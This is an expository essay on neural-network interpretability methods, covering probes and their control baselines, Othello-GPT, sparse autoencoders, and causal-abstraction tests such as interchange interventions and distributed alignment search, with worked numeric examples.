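A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. They keep the network's weights fixed, run many inputs through it, record the activations at one layer, and label each record with the correct value of the property. Then they train the probe on some of the labeled records and test it on the rest. Probes can do well even on networks with random weights, which have not learned any steps, so a probe's success alone does not show that a network works out the property as one of its steps.

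Much of the early work concerned parts of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a probe that labels it correctly in both sentences needs some information about the surrounding words. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the activations by fixed weights, adds up the products to get a score for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one or more layers, so it can do more of the calculation itself.

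### What survives a random layer

Suppose an untrained layer receives the numbers 3 and 12, and its random weights happen to turn them into 2 × 3 + 12 = 18 and 3 − 12 = −9. Adding the two outputs and dividing by 3 gives back 3. Subtracting twice the second output from the first and dividing by 3 gives back 12. The same steps work for any pair of numbers, so a linear probe can read either input off this layer. With enough examples, a nonlinear probe could also learn to output their product, 36. The multiplication would then take place in the probe, as it does in the decoder for the sheet of paper. Real layers also replace some numbers with zero, which destroys information, but a wide layer mixes its inputs in hundreds of different ways and usually keeps enough information to recover them.

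Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the point exact. They measure how much the activations *R* reveal about a property *T* by their mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is our uncertainty about the property *T*, in bits, before we look at the activations *R*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is our uncertainty afterwards. No calculation can increase the information that its input holds about *T* (the data-processing inequality). A network calculates its activations from a sentence *S*, so they cannot hold more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so the activations cannot hold less information either, and *I*(*T*; *R*) = *I*(*T*; *S*).

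The proof is about the language model BERT, but no step depends on the model being trained. An untrained network that gives every sentence different activations also holds all the information about the sentence's grammar, and so does a sheet of paper with the sentence printed on it. A perfect probe would do equally well on all three, so its success would teach us only about the language, not the network.

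Real probes are imperfect, so Pimentel and colleagues also ran experiments in eleven languages. They compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The best probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and the best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23, a gain of only 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. This could not happen with perfect probes, because BERT's activations determine the word, so the shortfall must come from the difficulty of training probes on limited data. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's gain over fastText was at most about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers study how easily a probe can extract the information, but did not offer a measure of ease.

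### Random labels as a check on the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They used ELMo, another 2018 language model, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

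They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one can memorise an invented vocabulary almost as well as it labels English. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Researchers commonly used probes of that size and tried to restrain them with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably make probes more selective, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

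Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

This explanation also makes the control task harder to interpret. If some layers make words easier to identify, a high score on random tags is partly due to the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity for a different reason. They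 argue that the best solution to the control task is a list of words and their tags, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is having memorised its words.

A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from the written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,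 the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This control makes better use of random labels than a general test of memory does, because it accounts for a specific shortcut that the researchers had reason to suspect.

A highly selective probe may still succeed on an untrained network, because random labels test how much the probe can memorise, not whether training contributed to the property being probed.

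### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort a probe needs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send a description of a trained probe, followed by whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions. The message will be short if a simple probe predicts the labels well, but long if the probe has to memorise thousands of unrelated facts, because its description must then include them.

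In another version of the scheme, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the labels for 0.1% of the data, both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch of labels. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total message is short if the probe learns from few examples. Voita and Titov found that the two versions gave similar results.

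Voita and Titov's training data contained 950,028 part-of-speech tags, which would take about 5.2 million bits to send without a probe. With a probe on the activations of ELMo's first layer, the description length, including the bits needed to send the probe, was about 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for random tags. On ELMo's word vectors, which represent each word before the model takes account of its context, a standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits (267,000, compared with 163,000). When Voita and Titov tried ten different probe designs on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but description length was never shorter for them.

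They then tested a nearly untrained network, keeping ELMo's trained word vectors but replacing all the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, a probe reached 95.7% accuracy on the random layers and 97.8% on the trained ones. In the version where Alice doesn't send the probe, sending the tags took 462,000 bits with the word vectors alone, 294,000 with the random layers and 192,000 with the best trained layer. Description length therefore separates a trained network from a random one more clearly than accuracy does, but the random layers still produced about 60% of the saving that the best trained layer did. The random layers help because they mix information about neighbouring words into each word's activations, which is useful for telling a noun from a verb even without training.

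A decoder with a short description can still carry out a long calculation, but a probe with two or three layers can't, because it performs only a fixed number of operations. The measure does depend on how Alice and Bob agree to encode the probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that one can choose an encoding that favours some probes over others.

### How powerful a probe should be

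Pimentel and colleagues found that always choosing the simplest probe available leads to absurd results. The best representation for many standard tasks is then a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for a particular word. Even randomly generated codes for words almost always beat BERT. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which a one-hot code provides in the plainest form.

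"Pareto Probing" proposes training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. One measure of complexity is how well a probe can fit training data whose labels have been shuffled. One representation is better than another if it allows higher accuracy at the same complexity. The paper also argues that some probing tasks are too easy. English words are seldom ambiguous in their part of speech, so even a poor representation does well at predicting it. When the task was to work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, BERT was far ahead of representations that ignore context.

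A curve of this kind doesn't show which level of complexity matters for a particular network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same design as the component that reads the activations next, because that component cannot use anything its design doesn't allow it to extract. For example, if a layer holds two numbers and the next component can only add, it doesn't matter that a more powerful probe could multiply them.

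They applied the principle to attention heads, since no other component of such a model has access to more than one word at a time. A head compares each word with every other and assigns a weight to each pair. They gave their probe the same form and trained it to put high weights on the links of a sentence's syntax tree, which connect each word to the one it depends on. They estimated that an English sentence holds an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and their probe extracted 28.0 of them from the seventh layer of BERT. A more restricted probe, like those in earlier work, extracted only 23. Training made a difference here, because the attention probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained network with BERT's design.

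The researchers then looked at the weights that BERT's own attention heads assign. No single head produced anything close to a syntax tree. Several heads may produce one together, but the experiment does not show whether BERT uses the trees at all. The principle sets a reasonable limit on the decoder by allowing only calculations that the next component could perform with suitable weights, but a claim that BERT builds syntax trees is about the weights it actually has.

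### Othello-GPT and the choice of variable

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its input was only the names of squares, such as E3 or D6, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

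To check that the model was not just repeating games it had seen, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any games that began with it. The retrained model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. They then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

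| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even on the untrained network, a probe does much better than always answering "empty", which would be wrong about half the time, so some information about which squares the players have used survives the random layers. A more powerful, nonlinear probe hardly lowers the error on the untrained network, but it lowers the error to 1.7% on the trained one. The nonlinear probe therefore can't be computing the whole board from a scrambled list of moves, and training must have put the board into a form that the probe can read.

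Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's poor results that the model did not represent the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reversed this conclusion by labeling squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. With these labels, linear probes could recover the state of the board.

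Suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on a particular square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" from that activation. To find the disc's colour, it would have to treat +1 as black on black's turn and as white on white's turn, so no fixed weight gives the right answer on both. Even if a second activation recorded whose turn it is, as +1 for black and −1 for white, the colour would depend on the product of the two activations, which a nonlinear probe can compute but a linear one can't.

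The two sets of labels carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, so the experiment's result depends on which variable the researchers look for. Unlike a mapping contrived to fit the result, theirs treats every square and every move the same way, even though they chose it after the other labels had failed. The mapping also has a plausible rationale, since the rules of Othello are the same for both players and concern only a player's own discs and the opponent's. More generally, when a probe fails to find evidence of an algorithm, the researcher may only have been looking for the wrong variable.

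Both studies also intervened on the model. Li and colleagues altered its activations until the output of their nonlinear probe showed that one disc had changed colour, and they could control which moves the model predicted this way. The later study got accurate control just by adding vectors to the activations. These experiments are much better evidence that the model uses its representation of the board than any probe's accuracy is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board and represent it in very similar ways.

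### Testing against randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. They found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan contains so many small regions that, if each is tested separately, some will match by chance.

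*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a network. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a version of BERT with completely random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions in which these averages varied at every layer, and tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Many tests at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 will produce about one false positive in twenty, and the random network appeared to contain directions for sentiment. The researchers deliberately omitted the standard correction for multiple tests, which would probably remove these correlations. A simple probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance.

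Correcting for luck is no help when a probe succeeds because the words of a review survive the random layers. A reader who could see only the words "awful" and "superb" would also beat chance. The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with randomised copies. One runs the same analysis on *B* networks of the same design with random weights and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

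If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get *p* below 0.05 if none does as well as the trained one.

The results depended strongly on the property. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also hold information about parts of speech, but a probe can get much of it from the words themselves, so its accuracy there is not evidence that the network computed it.

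The third property was the location of places. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read latitude and longitude off a language model's activations for place names, and took this as a sign that the model contains a map of the world. The new test used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and kept its trained word vectors while randomising everything above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and after passing through the random layers they still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and by the end of the network they did much better than the random layers. So the later layers add something, but most of what the probe finds is already in the word vectors.

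Researchers have to choose what to randomise. The word vectors in this test were trained, so it could not detect anything the model had learned about geography at that stage. A control that also randomised the word vectors would have counted what they encode as learned by the model. Researchers can also randomise the labels instead of the network. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two methods equivalent for choosing a probe, but random networks are the more direct comparison for a claim about what a network has learned. Even a very low *p*-value is evidence only that training made the property easier to read. The network may never use the property, or may use it in an algorithm quite different from the one the researcher has in mind.

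### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher using a probe must name a property in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders are supposed to find properties on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and reconstructs each list of activations by adding up a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will stand for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or DNA sequences. If so, the features would be natural candidates for the variables of an algorithm.

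A large dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model writes an explanation of each feature based on passages where the feature is active, and the researchers test whether a model given that explanation can predict where the feature is active in other passages. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to randomised versions of them. In the largest model, the explanations scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

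The random networks have real features, but very simple ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. In the trained model, they became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building up more abstract concepts. "Active on the word 'serendipitous'" is an accurate explanation and easy to check, so it gets a high score even though the network has only passed the word along. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and they mention work on chess in which the trained network gave clearly better features than a random one.

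Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, in another they fixed the patterns that determine when each feature is active, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, these restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for using single features as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's output.

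The third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the true features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 71% of the variation. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore describe a network's activations quite accurately using variables that are mostly not the ones that produced them.

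## A network that compares pairs and the causal test for an algorithm

A probe can find a quantity that a network never uses, so researchers also test algorithm claims by changing the activations they think hold the algorithm's variables. They then check whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction defines implementation in terms of such experiments.

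Its standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. AABB and ABCD get a yes, and ABCC gets a no. Psychologists use the task because it requires recognising a relation between relations. Chimpanzees can do it, pigeons have not managed it, and some researchers argued that neural networks would never generalise correctly on such tasks. The obvious procedure is to compare the objects in the first pair, compare those in the second pair, and then compare the two results.

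### The procedure as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the procedure in this form as a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1. *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, an operation engineers call XNOR. *B*₂ compares *A*₃ and *A*₄ in the same way, and the answer *C* compares *B*₁ and *B*₂. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 0 and *C* = 0.

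An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and lets the rest of the model run. If we fix *B*₂ at 1 on this input, *B*₂ no longer depends on *A*₃ and *A*₄, and *C* becomes 1. Most familiar kinds of program can be written as models of this kind. The variables can be the squares of a Turing machine's tape or the components of Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata. In a neural network, the activations are the variables and the weights determine the rules.

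### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that solves the task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four activations each, and one output. Its weights are:

```
W1 =   1  -1   0   0     W2 =   1  -1   1   0     W3 =   1
      -1   1   0   0            1  -1   1   0            1
       0   0   1  -1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
       0   0  -1   1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
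```

Each row holds the weights for one incoming number and each column those for one activation in the next layer, where negative sums become zero. (The paper prints the last two weights of *W*₃ without their minus signs, which would make the network wrong whenever both pairs differ. The signs do appear in the formula for a larger version of the network by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*.)

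Every layer, including the output, replaces negative results with 0. The first layer subtracts the members of each pair from each other in both directions. If the first pair matches, the first two activations are both 0. If it differs, one of them is 1. The third and fourth activations represent the second pair in the same way. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be 0 for a pair that matches and 1 for a pair that differs. The second layer computes *d*₁ − *d*₂, *d*₂ − *d*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂. The output layer computes the gap between *d*₁ and *d*₂, minus 0.99 times their sum. The output is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 means yes.

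To match the circuit to the network, we pair *B*₁ with the first two activations of the first layer and *B*₂ with the other two. Each *B* is 1 if its two activations are equal. *C* is 1 if the output is 0. We ignore the second hidden layer because nothing in the circuit corresponds to it.

We can test the match with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its state with the value it takes on another input, the source. The last row of the table shows the base run after we copy in the source's first two activations.

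| Run | First layer | Second layer | Output | *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source: 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base after the swap | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The answer to both inputs is no. According to the circuit, carrying *B*₁ over from the source should make the base combine two differing pairs and change the answer to yes. The network's output does change to 0, which means yes.

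The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network if this kind of agreement holds without exception. The definition requires us to sort the network's variables into groups that don't overlap, with one group for each variable of the algorithm and perhaps some variables left over. Each group needs a map from its values to the values of the algorithm's variable. Let τ be the resulting translation of the network's whole state, and ω the translation of interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

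τ(state of the network after *i*) = state of the algorithm after ω(*i*)

Under the definition, the maps need not label values that no input produces, so the test covers only values that occur. For example, no input makes the first two activations both 1. If we set both to 1, they would be equal and so would seem to stand for a match, but the network would treat them as a difference of 2 and give the wrong answer when the second pair matched.

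With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for a swap of *B*₁. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* compares three shapes, so it has 81 possible inputs. That gives 6,561 combinations for a swap of one variable and 531,441 for a swap of both from separate sources. A program accompanying the paper verifies that the network and the algorithm always agree.

Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. IIA is a stricter test when the inputs differ, and the Stanford AI Lab notes that a network with perfect accuracy can still have an IIA below 100%.

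### Why trained networks need an alignment map

In the hand-built network, each comparison has its own activations. Training doesn't usually produce this separation. Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a single activation often carries information about several things, and that a network can represent more features than it has activations by letting the features overlap.

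A small network in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows the difficulty. It computes AND, so it should answer yes only if its inputs *p* and *q* are both 1. Its two hidden activations are

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

and it answers yes if they add up to more than 1.8. The four possible inputs give sums of 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so the network is always right.

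Suppose we claim that *h*₁ holds *p* and *h*₂ holds *q*. We take *p* = 0, *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = 1, *q* = 1 as the source. If the claim is right, copying *h*₁ from the source into the base should change the answer from no to yes. But *h*₁ only rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while *h*₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too low for a yes. The answer is still no, so the claim fails the test.

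The failure came from the axes we had chosen to describe the hidden layer, which does contain both inputs. The layer holds the point (*p*, *q*) rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating it back gives exactly *p* as the first coordinate and *q* as the second. We can then copy the first coordinate from the source, rotate the result forward again, and let the network continue. This changes both activations, to 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the answer is yes.

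*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a list of a network's activations into a new list of the same length. Each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinates in the new list, and the remaining coordinates hold whatever is irrelevant to those variables. The map has to be invertible because researchers alter the new list and must then turn it back into activations before the network can continue.

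### Searching for the rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation of a layer with hundreds of activations, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it. They first choose an algorithm, a layer of the trained network, and how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables may occupy. They then pick many combinations of base and source inputs and run the algorithm to find what the answer to each base input should be after the swap.

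The search starts with some rotation *R* of the layer's activations. For each combination, the researchers run the network on both inputs, rotate both sets of activations, and replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source. The activations that go back into the network are

*R*⁻¹(coordinates kept from the base + coordinates copied from the source)

The network finishes its calculation, and the researchers compare its output with the algorithm's answer. They then adjust *R* slightly to reduce the error and repeat, using gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. (The Stanford AI Lab describes a method that does the opposite, called interchange intervention training, in which researchers fix the match in advance and train the network until it conforms to the algorithm.)

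The original method leaves the number of coordinates to trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this step with boundaries that the search learns along with the rotation, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with billions of weights.

### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the hierarchical equality task, representing each object by a list of random numbers. The networks made no mistakes on objects that had not appeared in training. The researchers then tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes both comparisons before combining them. The second computes only the first comparison and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the final step. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm, where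 0.50 is about chance level.

| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Ordinary accuracy could not have distinguished these algorithms, but IIA clearly excludes the third. It doesn't separate the first two algorithms, and it shouldn't, because a network that stores both comparisons also stores the first comparison. The scores fall after layer 1, presumably because the network has started to combine the comparisons by then.

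The rotation was essential. When the researchers searched layer 1 for groups of whole neurons that could represent the two comparisons, the best IIA was 0.60. With a rotation, one coordinate per comparison was enough to reach 0.88.

These scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the best of several settings and three attempts, measured on the same examples that the search learned from. But the search failed to find the first object despite having the same advantages. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran it on networks with random weights, which solve the task only half the time. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA at all. IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 input numbers, because a wide random layer contains so many accidental mechanisms that the search can find some that help. They took these results as a sign that the method can't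 create new behaviour out of random structure, though the evidence for this is weaker in very wide layers than in narrow ones.

Their other experiment tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. BERT has to predict whether the first sentence implies the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm has two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the word in the first sentence implies the word that replaces it. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, the search found a rotation with an IIA of 100%.

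The coordinates that the researchers assigned to the relation between the words in BERT's ninth layer seem to hold the two words rather than the relation itself, like the sheet of paper with "3 × 12" on it. The researchers learned a second rotation inside those coordinates and found that they split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The perfect IIA did not reveal this because copying a representation of "taxi" and "car" from another input has the same effect on the answer as copying the conclusion that one implies the other, provided that the later layers draw the conclusion themselves. In the equality networks, the same check did not split the first comparison into the objects compared. The IIA for the first object was about 0.51, so those networks had made the comparison by the first layer.

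### Implementation under a translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their definition of implementation on this procedure. They call any invertible re-description of a system's variables a translation. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation. They first propose this as a necessary condition for implementation, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction", and later say they are inclined to accept it as a full account. The definition also needs a class of allowed translations. Rotations of a single layer were enough for the equality networks, but the definition does not limit the class to rotations, and they describe a circuit that shows how much such a limit matters.

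The circuit has the same four inputs as before and two intermediate variables. *D*₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, like *B*₁. But *D*₂ depends on all four inputs and is the answer to the whole task, which the output *C* copies. Nothing in the circuit separately compares the second pair, and *D*₁ affects neither *D*₂ nor *C*.

Even so, this circuit translates exactly into the stepwise one. We set *B*₁ to *D*₁, and we set *B*₂ to 1 if *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This works because we can infer the second comparison from the first comparison and the answer.

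| *D*₁ | *D*₂ (the answer) | *B*₁ | *B*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row on the left has exactly one counterpart on the right, so the translation is invertible and loses nothing.

To satisfy the definition, every intervention on the stepwise circuit must correspond to some operation on this one. For example, to fix *B*₁ at 0, we have to fix *D*₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for *D*₂, which would otherwise still give the old answer. The new rule has to give the answer that would have resulted if the first pair had differed. The operations are as follows.

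| Intervention on the stepwise circuit | New rule for *D*₁ | New rule for *D*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fix *B*₁ at 1 | always 1 | 1 if the third and fourth inputs are equal |
| Fix *B*₁ at 0 | always 0 | 1 if the third and fourth inputs differ |
| Fix *B*₂ at 1 | unchanged | copy *D*₁ |
| Fix *B*₂ at 0 | unchanged | the opposite of *D*₁ |

Operations that edit a variable's rule, instead of just fixing its value, must take account of earlier edits. If we have already fixed *B*₂ at 1 and now fix *B*₁ at 0, *D*₂ must stop depending on the third and fourth inputs and become a constant 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard require the whole set of operations to behave like ordinary interventions in two ways. Changing *B*₁ and *B*₂ in either order must give the same result, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. The operations on this circuit meet both requirements.

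The circuit also passes every interchange intervention. For example, we can use the same inputs as for the hand-built network, with 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0, 1, 1 as the source. The base gives *D*₁ = 1 and *D*₂ = 0, which translate into *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₂ = 0. The source has *B*₁ = 0. Replacing the base's *B*₁ with the source's makes both *B*s 0, which translates back into *D*₁ = 0 and *D*₂ = 1. The output copies *D*₂, so it is 1, as the stepwise algorithm predicts.

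But the translation performed most of the computation in this test. It recovered the second comparison by checking *D*₁ against *D*₂, which the circuit never does. It then compared the two *B*s to get the new value of *D*₂, which is the last step of the algorithm. The circuit only copied the result to its output. The objection about the decoder applies here too, except that the calculation happens while the experimenter carries out the intervention.

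The two circuits also respond differently to a fault. The stepwise circuit gives the wrong answer if *B*₁ gets stuck at the wrong value, but the other circuit still gives the right answer if *D*₁ does. The translation is consistent with this, because a wrong *D*₁ translates into a wrong *B*₁ and a wrong *B*₂, and the two errors cancel. Someone who knows the translation will therefore never make a false prediction. Someone who has only heard that the circuit implements the stepwise algorithm would wrongly expect damage to the one component that makes the first comparison to make the answer wrong.

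Many people will feel that the circuit doesn't really implement the stepwise algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this feeling to our sense of what makes a good explanation, and they still accept the translation because it gives us full control of the circuit. But they concede that the translation has a strange consequence for representation. If something in the circuit represents the fact that the first pair matches, it has to be something like the operation that makes the circuit represent that fact, not simply a set of states.

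### Which translations to allow

One might try to exclude the circuit by allowing only translations under which fixing a variable in one description always means fixing something in the other. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out what this rule would permit, starting from a constructive abstraction in which each of the algorithm's variables has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of description is guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks only if it re-describes each block separately and then perhaps rearranges the coordinates. Any change that mixes blocks will spoil at least one such abstraction, though it may leave others intact.

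Their example of the damage resembles the circuit. It starts with two variables that can each be 0 or 1, and replaces the first with a new variable that is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. Fixing the original first variable at 0 now means copying the second variable into the new one, so the intervention no longer sets anything to a constant.

The theorem helps when researchers already know which coordinates belong together. It can't provide the rule for finding them in a trained network, because a rotation also mixes coordinates. If we treat each hidden activation of the AND network as a block, the 20-degree rotation that revealed *p* and *q* mixes the two blocks. A ban on mixing would therefore rule out both this rotation and the translation of the circuit.

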